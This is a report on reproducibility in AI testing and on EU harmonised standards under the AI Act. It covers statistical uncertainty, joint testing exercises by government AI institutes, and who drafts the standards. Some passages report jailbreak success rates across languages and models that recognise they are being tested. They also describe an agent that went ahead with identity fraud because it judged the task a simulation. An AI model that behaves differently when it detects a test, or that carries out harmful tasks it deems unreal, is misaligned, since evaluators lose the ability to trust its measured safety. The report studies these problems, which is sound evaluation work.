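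The data are therefore consistent with both a model that clearly fails the rule and one that clearly passes. If the true ratio is exactly 0.806 and two laboratories each draw their own sample of 1,000 applicants per group, each has about a 42% chance of measuring a ratio below 0.8. They will reach opposite verdicts almost half the time, even if neither makes a mistake.

Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many applicants. The table assumes the measured ratio stays at 0.806.

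| Applicants per group | 95% interval | Does it settle whether the ratio is above 0.8? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.745 to 0.872 | No |
| 4,000 | 0.775 to 0.839 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.787 to 0.827 | No |
| 100,000 | 0.8001 to 0.813 | Yes, barely |

The bank would need about 96,000 applicants per group to distinguish 0.806 from 0.8, and few lenders have that many. A criterion therefore needs a rule for intervals that include the threshold. A committee could require the whole interval to lie above 0.8, which protects applicants but fails many fair models tested on little data. It could instead fail a model only if the whole interval lies below 0.8, which lets small lenders' models pass when the data are inconclusive. Either rule is better than comparing 0.806 with 0.8 and ignoring the interval.

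### What a score is a score of

The two laboratories could get matching ratios by testing the same 2,000 applicants, but they would know little more about the next 2,000. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's February 2026 publication on statistics for AI testing, draws a similar distinction for language models between benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

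Generalised accuracy needs a wider uncertainty interval than accuracy on the fixed set of test questions, because it has to allow for chance in which questions ended up in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set even when nobody can tell which is better at such questions in general. Evaluators often report one percentage without saying which accuracy they mean.

NIST recommends considering the generalised linear mixed model, a method other fields already use, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST tried it on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower intervals. The method needs more assumptions about the data, though evaluators can check some of them.

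The method can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, a model tended to give the same answer to a question each time, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic problems, the models were less consistent from one attempt to the next. An evaluator could probably get a more precise score by adding new questions to the table test and repeating the existing questions in the logic test.

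Inconsistent answers are normal because a language model usually chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero does not remove all the variation, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is a group of government testing bodies. One remaining cause is the way a provider's computers group requests into batches.

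### Three institutes test one model

The same network, under an earlier name, has run three exercises to find out what happens when several bodies test together. In the first, its American, British and Singaporean members tested one openly available model, Llama-3.1 405B (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The tests included GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The SQuAD2.0 score, F1, combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

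| Institute | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD2.0 F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8% (± 0.6) | 73.3 (± 0.4) | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4% (± 0.5) | 82.7 (± 0.3) | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

All three laboratories had given the model eight worked examples for GSM8K and asked it to reason step by step, yet their first results differed by more than five points. They shared their code and read the model's answers together. The differences came from how the software extracted the final answer from the text and how long an answer it allowed. If only Singapore had run the test, its score of 89.9% would have seemed to depend only on the model.

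Nobody had made a mistake with the reading scores, which differed because the American team had spent more time on its prompt. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in the US and failed in the other two countries. The British and American margins of error, 0.4 and 0.3 points, did not allow for a different prompt, and the gap between the two scores was more than twenty times as large as either margin.

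A standard could require the same prompt for every model, but a prompt that suits one model may work poorly with another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring answers in the same way, but choosing how far to standardise the prompts according to the purpose of the test. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do may adapt the prompt to it. They should keep some questions aside for the final score, typically 20–30% of the set, and adapt the prompt using only the rest. Otherwise they risk tuning the prompt to the test.

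### Changing the language and the grader

The second exercise tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into breaking its instructions. A third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language then checked its judgements.

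Changing a test's language could greatly change the result. Japan's team found that attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. A certificate based on English tests would be weak evidence that the first model is safe for Japanese users.

Some differences came from the translation. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds harmless. Laws also differ between countries. A prompt about using a T. S. Eliot poem without permission no longer tested misuse when the Canadian team assessed it, because his copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. So even a correct literal translation can test something different.

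The automated judge's verdicts differed from people's on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, but on 5% or fewer in four of the ten languages. In the Japanese team's data, such errors roughly halved one model's measured failure rate. People found 81 of its 400 answers unacceptable (about 20%), while the automated judge flagged 41 of those 81 and no others (about 10%). For the second model, the judge flagged 11 of the 30 answers that people found unacceptable.

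The judge often accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The human reviewers could see the judge's verdicts and which model had written each answer, so agreement might have been even lower if they had worked blind. Human verdicts are also imperfect, as the disagreements between assessors over security controls showed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' own account of the exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), calls for more detailed grading rules.

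The third exercise dealt with agents, which take several steps and use tools such as email or a web search. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. This time the institutes hid the automated verdicts from the human assessors. The two automated judges disagreed with the assessors in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to UK AISI's shorter summary, *International joint testing exercise*. The models and tasks differed from those in the second exercise, so hiding the verdicts may not be why the rates were higher. Agents are also harder to grade. If an agent starts a fraudulent transfer and then stops to ask a question, one assessor may see partial compliance and another a safe pause.

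### Repeated attempts and broken test environments

A second part of the third exercise tested two other models on hacking puzzles. The institutes gave each model ten attempts at each task, then varied the temperature, the prompt, the tools and the amount of text the model could process. Seah and colleagues found that the choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Higher temperatures reduced the success rate of the model they call E, but not that of model F. (UK AISI's summary has the two models the other way round.)

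The finding about prompts seems to contradict the result of the reading test in the first exercise. The results probably differ because an agent can recover from a poor start over many steps, while a reading test scores one answer. Either way, a committee cannot assume that a setting that was harmless in one test will be harmless in another.

On one of the two benchmarks, model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but failed them in others, and model E did the same with 39. If a laboratory had allowed only one attempt per task, many of these results would have depended on luck. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and changed little between five and ten.

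A model's score also depends on how repeated attempts are combined. If a model solves a task in 30% of attempts, its average score is 30%, but its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 97%. The 97% figure suits a test of whether a criminal could eventually get help from the model, while the 30% figure is more relevant to a customer who will ask once.

The test environment can also have faults. In one puzzle, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and this caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 40% of model F's failures and 13% of model E's. The models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, so the faults did not cause every failure, but the faults may have made both models look less capable than they are.

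Singapore has also tried a different arrangement, the Global AI Assurance Pilot (2025), in which its AI Verify Foundation paired companies that already used generative AI with specialist testing firms. Pairing is a good way to learn which tests a business needs, but it cannot show whether a second firm would have got the same result, because that requires at least two firms to test the same product.

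### What a test report has to record

The model itself can change between two tests. A provider may update it without changing its name, and different companies may host the same model with different limits or with its numbers stored less precisely to save computing power. The table, based on the network's guide and the problems found in the joint exercises, lists what a second laboratory would need to know about each source of variation.

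| Source of variation | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Number of cases, how the tester chose them, and a confidence interval |
| Random outputs | Temperature and similar settings, attempts per question, and the rule for combining them |
| Prompt wording | The exact prompts, earlier versions, and the questions used for tuning |
| Language | A separate result for each language, who checked the translation, and which country's law applied |
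| Software around the model | Version of the test code, tools, length limits, full logs, and any tasks left out because of faults |
| Automated grader | The grading model, its instructions, and its agreement with people on a sample |
| Model updates | Exact version, hosting company, test date, and the changes that require a new test |

Official guidance on this is recent. NIST announced a draft guide in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and asked for comments by the end of March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, and the network's guide builds on it. NIST (2026) also sought comments until October on a broader framework for testing AI. The guidance is voluntary, and the network does not say which steps a tester with little money should put first. A complete record would have shown straight away that the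 SQuAD2.0 prompts differed, but not which of the three scores to use.

### Stable properties instead of identical outputs

Ordinary software is easier to test than an AI system. Levene and colleagues use the example of a program that sorts numbers. Only one order is correct, so any other result means a bug. Testers judge an AI system by its share of correct decisions, which can change with new data.

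Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose defining reproducibility differently: the properties that two laboratories measure should remain stable when conditions vary in a controlled way, even if the outputs are not identical. The tester would fix the software versions and the starting values of the random-number generator, and take a baseline measurement. The tester would then change one condition at a time, such as the wording of a prompt or the noise in an image, and record how much the result changed. Providers would supply a packaged test environment so that another laboratory could easily repeat the work.

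The melanoma detector might have a baseline sensitivity of 95%. If a second laboratory got 94% with a different camera and type of computer, the result would be stable under a rule that allowed two percentage points either way. If it got 85%, the detector would fail the stability check, and the baseline figure would be a poor guide to its performance in most clinics.

This definition fits AI much better than a demand for identical outputs, which a laboratory may be able to meet only under conditions that no real user has. But the allowance of two points is another threshold that somebody has to set and justify. The average can also stay the same while individual decisions change. The detector could find 95 of 100 cancers in both laboratories but miss a different five patients in each. The standard should therefore also require laboratories to measure how often the system changes its decision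 about the same person.

A stable result can still be wrong, so agreement between laboratories cannot replace evidence of construct validity. If every laboratory used the automated judge from the Japanese test, they might all report a failure rate of about 10% when human judges would report 20%.

Updates need their own rule, because repeating the full evaluation after each one could cost too much. Bisconti and Galisai suggest deciding in advance which properties to monitor continuously, which to test periodically and which changes require a formal reassessment. A new type of camera would probably require a formal reassessment.

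### What metrology can offer

Metrology, the science of measurement, has dealt with differences between laboratories for more than a century. In *Do we need a new paradigm when measuring the trustworthiness of AI?*, Bhandari, who works at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, explains that national metrology institutes like his maintain their country's measurement standards and link other measurements to the international system of units, with a stated uncertainty. This link, called traceability, is why a reading of 300 g in a helmet test can mean the same thing in two laboratories.

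Fairness has no unit of measurement, and no metrology institute keeps a reference sample of it. Bhandari argues that trustworthiness depends so heavily on context that metrologists will have to add qualitative methods, including assessments of how a system affects people. He suggests that the institutes first agree on which characteristics to measure. That would be useful, but they would face the same disagreements over definitions that standards bodies already have.

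Metrology's methods for handling uncertainty are easier to transfer. An uncertainty budget lists each source of error with its estimated size and combines them into a total. Suppose a chatbot's score has a standard uncertainty of 1 percentage point from sampling, 2 from prompt wording and 1.5 from the grader. If these are independent, the total is √(1² + 2² + 1.5²), or about 2.7 points. Using four times as many questions would halve the sampling part but reduce the total only to about 2.5. The tester would do better to try more prompt wordings or improve the grader.

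Laboratories could also borrow the idea of a reference material, a sample with known properties used to check equipment. An open model that never changes could serve as one. Each laboratory would test it first, and one that got 89.9% when the others got 96% would look for a fault before testing any products. This would catch errors in the software, but not errors that all the laboratories share.

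### How tests expire

A helmet test can stay the same for decades, but AI tests become less useful over time for three reasons. The test questions may have been in a model's training data, a problem that helmet tests don't have, so a high score partly reflects memory. Scores may also become so high that they no longer separate good systems from better ones, which evaluators call saturation. Lastly, someone may find faults in the test itself.

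GSM8K was already close to saturation in the first joint exercise. The best score was 96.4%, which left only 3.6 points for improvement, while Singapore's software error had lowered the model's score by 6.3 points. When scores are this close to the maximum, differences between laboratories can easily be larger than differences between models.

In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, had lost its value as a benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Translated tests can also have faults. For *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Kranti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues checked recent French and Telugu test sets by hand and found several errors.

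Keeping the questions secret, as MLCommons does with AILuminate, slows the first kind of decay. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on unseen data, beginning with models that handle both images and text. But outsiders cannot inspect a secret test for faults or repeat it themselves. A standard could reduce this problem by giving the questions to a few approved laboratories and publishing each set when it is retired.

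The standard should also state when a test expires. It could, for example, require new questions every year, or sooner if the best systems score above 95% or an audit finds too many faulty questions. Each result would then need to include the test's version number. To keep old and new results comparable, laboratories could run both versions on the same few systems before retiring the old one.

### When a model recognises the test

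Recent models can often detect that they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). A good result may therefore show only how a model behaves when it detects a test. Repeating the test in more laboratories does not help, because the model may detect it in every one.

Recognising a test does not always improve an agent's behaviour. In the third joint exercise, an agent asked to create a fake identity and apply for a social security number went ahead, describing the task as a simulation. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed aware that its surroundings were not real. An agent that treats a test as having no real consequences may do things it would refuse to do in use, so testers cannot assume that its real behaviour will be worse than its score.

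The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to report any sign that a model has recognised the test, and warns that a model may do so without mentioning it. More realistic tasks should help, but they cannot guarantee that the model will not recognise the test, so some evidence about its behaviour in use has to come from real use. If the bank's chatbot refused 95% of improper requests in the laboratory, the bank could have people review a random sample of real conversations and calculate the same rate. A large gap would be reason to distrust the laboratory figure, although it could also arise because real customers ask different things from testers.

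## Turning a criterion into a formal standard

Even if a committee writes a complete criterion for melanoma detectors, with a minimum sensitivity, test conditions and an expiry date, a supplier can ignore it and an authority has no particular reason to accept it. A formal standard gives the criterion more weight. In the EU, a provider that follows a cited harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity. The European Commission, replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, described such companies as "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law. A provider may prove compliance in another way, but the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the September 2025 letter that opened the inquiry, notes that following the standard can in practice be the only way.

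### The European route

EU product laws have relied on standards for technical detail since 1985. Private organisations write these standards, and two of them, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. A standard goes through six steps:

1. The Commission requests it. The AI request dates from May 2023, before the AI Act became law, and the Commission replaced it in June 2025. CEN and CENELEC have to report every six months, including on how they have helped small companies and civil society take part.
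2. JTC 21 drafts it. National standards bodies appoint the experts, who work in groups. Commission officials attend and explain the law, but they cannot vote and do not draft.
3. The public comments on the draft. National bodies run this enquiry, which is open to anyone.
4. The members of CEN and CENELEC, which are national bodies from 34 countries, hold a formal vote on the final text.
5. The Commission assesses the result against the Act and its own request.
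6. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity starts only at this point. A member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The Commission bases the assessment on a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible and show objectively whether a product complies. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

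This is close to the definition of a usable criterion. A standard that only repeated the Act's "appropriate level of accuracy" should fail the check for clarity. One that let each laboratory write its own prompt could fail the check for reproducibility, because different prompts can produce very different scores.

At this stage, the Commission can refuse to cite a standard whose minimum sensitivity seems too low, but it says it may not interfere with the technical content as long as the standard meets the legal objectives. It could instead issue its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

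### Two missed deadlines and a new timetable

In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, records what happened to the deadlines.

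| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request and extends the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
| July 2026 | The EU amends the AI Act and postpones the high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard |
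| 2 December 2027 | The rules start for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules start for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate |

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision to save time by letting an AI standard skip the formal vote if the result of the public enquiry is positive. JTC 21 then deals with the comments in the next version, which it starts preparing as soon as the first is out. CEN and CENELEC call this "an exceptional and temporary measure".

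Skipping the formal vote means a standard can be published with a known fault. For example, if a statistician points out during the enquiry that a bias test gives misleading results for small groups, JTC 21 can publish the test anyway and correct it later. The Commission could refuse to cite the faulty version, so its assessment becomes the main safeguard. The first standard to finish still had a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to iTeh Standards.

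The 2026 amendment responded to the delay by postponing the compliance deadlines. Recital 2 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that late standards and late preparations by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The deadline for the bank's loan model is now December 2027, 16 months later than before. The deadline for the melanoma detector, as medical software, would normally be August 2028, a year later than before.

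The extra time may still be too short. The draft standard on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, was due to reach the enquiry stage in February 2025 but got there on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late. Its listed publication date is 30 May 2027. The Commission took about three months to cite the first standard after its adoption. At the same pace, it would cite the logging standard around the end of August 2027, leaving loan-scoring providers about three months to apply it. If publication slipped by another 15 months, the standard would arrive after both of the new dates.

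Makers of general-purpose models are further from having a standard. The Commission had not requested one by October 2026, and instead points them to a code of practice. Following the code may help a company comply, but it does not give the company a presumption of conformity.

### The first result covers management

EN 18286:2026 is the first harmonised standard for the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The citation took effect nearly three and a half years after the original request.

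The standard specifies how providers of AI systems should set up and maintain a quality management system. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for tasks such as testing, managing data, monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents. These providers must also set out who is responsible for what.

For the supplier of the bank's loan model, this means having a procedure for testing the model and someone in charge of it. EN 18286 sets no performance thresholds, so it doesn't specify whether a selection-rate ratio of 0.806 is acceptable. It also doesn't specify which fairness metric the supplier should calculate.

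CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as one of the first building blocks of a larger set, which is more accurate than its earlier claim that "this standard changes everything". The presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, so an authority can still find that a conforming product breaches the rules on data or accuracy. A buyer who reads that a product "conforms to the harmonised standard for the AI Act" could easily assume that somebody has checked its accuracy.

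In its checklist, the Commission prefers requirements on products to requirements on companies, but EN 18286 consists of requirements on companies. This is hard to avoid because Article 17 is about how the company works. It may also help explain why this standard was finished first, since a committee can agree that a supplier must have a testing procedure without agreeing on the test.

### Where the other drafts stand

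All the other standards the Commission requested were still in development in October 2026. The table is based on Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal. In these codes, "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Draft |
|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 |
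| Bias | prEN 18283, covering concepts, measures and requirements |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1, in public enquiry since 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281 for computer vision; ISO/IEC 23282 for language processing |
| Robustness | No separate European draft listed |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 |

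Sources disagree about EN 18229 because JTC 21 has changed how the standard is divided into parts. In an older sheet from Portail Qualité, Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. The July 2026 sheet gives logging, transparency and oversight a part each. CEN's May 2026 draft is titled "Part 1: Logging", which fits the newer division. The subject of a reference to "EN 18229-2" therefore depends on its date.

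It is unclear where the new division covers accuracy and robustness. The Luxembourg sheet names only 17 of JTC 21's 35 current projects, so it may omit a relevant draft. The accuracy projects it does name are divided by type of task. The melanoma detector would come under computer vision and the bank's chatbot under language processing. For the loan model, the nearest match is a planned ISO/IEC standard on measuring performance in classification and similar tasks, which would extend the 2022 specification on classification. Judging by their titles, these documents cover how to measure performance. If so, a provider could learn from them how to calculate its detector's sensitivity but would still have to decide how high it should be.

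### What a draft requirement looks like

The logging draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, shows what a committee can require when a property has no obvious metric. It requires a system to automatically record events such as changes in its inputs, accuracy, security or data quality. The logs must help people notice when the system has become risky or changed substantially. They must also let the provider monitor the system after sale and the organisation using it monitor it day to day.

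The draft requires the provider to choose a level of detail that suits the product's intended purpose by answering set questions about what could go wrong. One is whether the harm would be irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause.

For the melanoma detector, the answer is plainly yes. A missed cancer may come to light only years later, so a supplier that deleted its logs after six months would fail. But one assessor might think two years is long enough and another might want ten. The rule would be easier to apply if a medical standard set the period, such as ten years for cancer screening. Even so, the draft is much more specific than "the system shall be traceable", because it ties the requirement to the harm and gives an assessor something to look for.

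The draft also explains traceability. The logs should let an authority reconstruct how the system was working and confirm that it was the version placed on the market and was operating within its intended purpose. That would help with models that change between two tests.

The draft also shows why the standards are slow to finish. It incorporates parts of EN 18286, the risk-management draft and an ISO/IEC standard on logging. It takes its definitions of "harm" and "hazard" from the risk-management draft, which is also unfinished. If JTC 21 changes those definitions, the logging experts may have to revise their text too.

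### Why Europe did not simply adopt international standards

International standards were available much earlier. By July 2026, the ISO/IEC committee on AI had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, while the European committee, JTC 21, had published 18 and was developing 35. CEN-CENELEC explains that JTC 21 adopts international documents where they fit, and the logging draft relies on one.

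The main objection to adopting more international standards, raised by the Joint Research Centre, is that they tend to protect the organisation using AI, while the AI Act is meant to protect people. For similar reasons, the Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17.

If the bank's model refuses 100 good applicants, the bank loses some interest, which may be a minor risk to its objectives, but the applicants could lose a home or a business. A risk assessment centred on the bank could rate the problem as low and still follow its own rules correctly. The European logging draft, by contrast, counts interference with fundamental rights as a harm.

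The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that in 2024 JTC 21 turned down joint development with ISO/IEC of two key standards needed for the Act. The decision gave the committee control over the text but added to its work when it was already late. Companies that sell worldwide may also have to follow two sets of rules.

Developing separate standards makes sense for risk management, where JTC 21 and ISO/IEC want to protect different things. It is harder to justify for measurement, because the formula for a false-positive rate is the same everywhere. JTC 21 could save time by adopting ISO/IEC's definitions and test procedures and writing only the requirements that depend on European law.

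### How the ISO/IEC and NIST routes differ

ISO/IEC standards come from a process that resembles the European one. National bodies send experts to negotiate a draft, then vote on it. Companies in dozens of countries can end up using the same standard, but it has no legal force unless a government or a contract refers to it. Because the draft has to satisfy so many countries, the experts are also likely to avoid the most political choices, such as how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

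NIST is a US government agency that writes its own guidance without needing national delegations to agree. It publishes drafts that anyone can read for free and asks for comments, as it did with its January 2026 draft on benchmark testing. This process is faster and more open, but the guidance is voluntary, and the government can intervene directly, as the White House did with NIST's risk framework in 2025.

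Independent certification could start before any of these bodies finishes, but it works better as a way of applying a standard than as a substitute for one. Without a shared criterion, each certifier has to choose its own metric and pass mark, and a supplier can choose the most lenient certifier. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* proposes consistency checks that at least address this weakness.

### Who writes the standards

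A committee that sets a minimum sensitivity of 90% instead of 95% is deciding how many missed cancers are acceptable. The Ombudsman's letter says more generally that CEN and CENELEC face "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. It is therefore important to know who sits on JTC 21, but outsiders mostly cannot find out.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the drafting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, disclose minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. Its legal argument relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that the Commission must monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org*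 (2024), it held that these standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the ones requested.

The Commission replied that participation is broader than the complaint suggests. It says a questionnaire JTC 21 sent its experts in March 2025 shows that more than half of the experts are from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia, or are independent. It also listed four organisations that receive EU money to represent interests that might otherwise be missing. The amounts are yearly averages for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part.

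| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the group drafting the risk, quality and conformity standards |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Seems mainly to follow the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads a group on widening participation |

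These facts are evidence against the idea that industry writes the standards alone, but they do not settle the complaint. The questionnaire results are on a platform that outsiders cannot open, and the Commission has no official figures of its own. "Independents" could include consultants with clients in the industry, which is one reason the campaigners want clients named. A head count is also a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay several people to attend every meeting for years, while the Commission itself acknowledges that the length and cost of the process make it hard for the funded groups to take part.

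CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the participating organisations, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what, or who they work for, without consent. The Commission also defended this secrecy. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard, and that the 2024 judgment therefore does not apply to drafts and minutes. It added that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

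The committee has already made its choices by the time a standard is cited, so the argument about drafts misses part of the problem, even if it is right in law. A patients' group can object to a minimum of 90% during the public enquiry, but it can't learn from the enquiry whether the committee began at 95%, or whether the experts who asked for a lower figure work for companies whose products would have failed at the higher one.

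The Commission had a better reason for rejecting the rules it applies to its own expert groups. Those experts must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying the same requirement to JTC 21 would exclude anyone employed by an AI provider and deprive the committee of much of its technical knowledge. But that objection does not apply to a rule that experts must name their employer, and consultants their clients, because it would exclude nobody. Some might speak less frankly under such a rule, and that has to be weighed against letting the public see who helped to set a threshold.

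CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI work. They cited a website, a LinkedIn group and the newsletter that ETUC coordinates, which had about 500 subscribers. These help people follow which drafts exist, but the complaint was about the interests behind particular choices, which these channels do not show.

In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), asked for a meeting on whether the Commission has legal means to require more transparency. In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to press CEN and CENELEC to open up their procedures, and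 made a series of suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced the decision under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Commission did not break the rules of good administration, but the campaigners' main concern had merit. The suggestions are not binding, and most of the drafts could be finished before anything changes. JTC 21 could make a modest improvement by publishing, with each standard, the experts' affiliations and its reasons for every threshold. Outsiders could then examine the most political choices without a transcript of every meeting.

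### Standardise now or wait

Committees have reason to wait for better methods before setting a standard. Bias benchmarks can rank the same models in opposite orders, and explanation methods often give conflicting explanations. If a committee wrote one of these into a harmonised standard, a provider could gain legal protection by passing a poor test. Correcting the mistake could take years, during which companies would build their products and paperwork around the test and gain commercial reasons to defend it.

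From December 2027, providers of loan-scoring software will have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements whether or not the standards exist, unless legislators postpone the dates again. Without standards, authorities will have to judge each provider's metrics and thresholds one at a time. Large companies can afford lawyers to defend their choices, so small ones would probably suffer most. Each postponement also delays protection for the people the rules are meant to help. Someone who is refused a loan because of a faulty model in early 2027, for example, won't be able to rely on these rules.

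Waiting to set a standard may not produce better methods either. A standards committee has to say what score is acceptable, which researchers seldom have to do, and a published threshold gives researchers something definite to test. If a standard required cancer detectors to have a sensitivity of 95%, hospitals could report how many cancers the approved detectors missed, and the next committee would have evidence that the first one didn't.

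Some parts of a criterion may be ready to standardise before others. Rules for logs, version records and test reports are ready now, as are formulas and shared vocabulary, because they depend little on unsettled science and remain useful when the metrics change. Thresholds can follow in fields that have data on outcomes, such as cancer detection. Requirements for explanations should probably wait, or appear first in a technical report, which CEN and CENELEC already use for guidance on data quality and environmental sustainability. A mistake in a technical report does less damage because the report gives no presumption of conformity.

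Standardising early is only safe if revision is quick. JTC 21 has promised to start revising any fast-tracked standard as soon as it is published, and it could do the same for every standard that contains a test or a threshold. It could also set a date on which each threshold lapses unless the committee confirms it with new evidence. Providers would dislike the uncertainty, but they could plan for a known date more easily than for a sudden withdrawal after a test had publicly failed.
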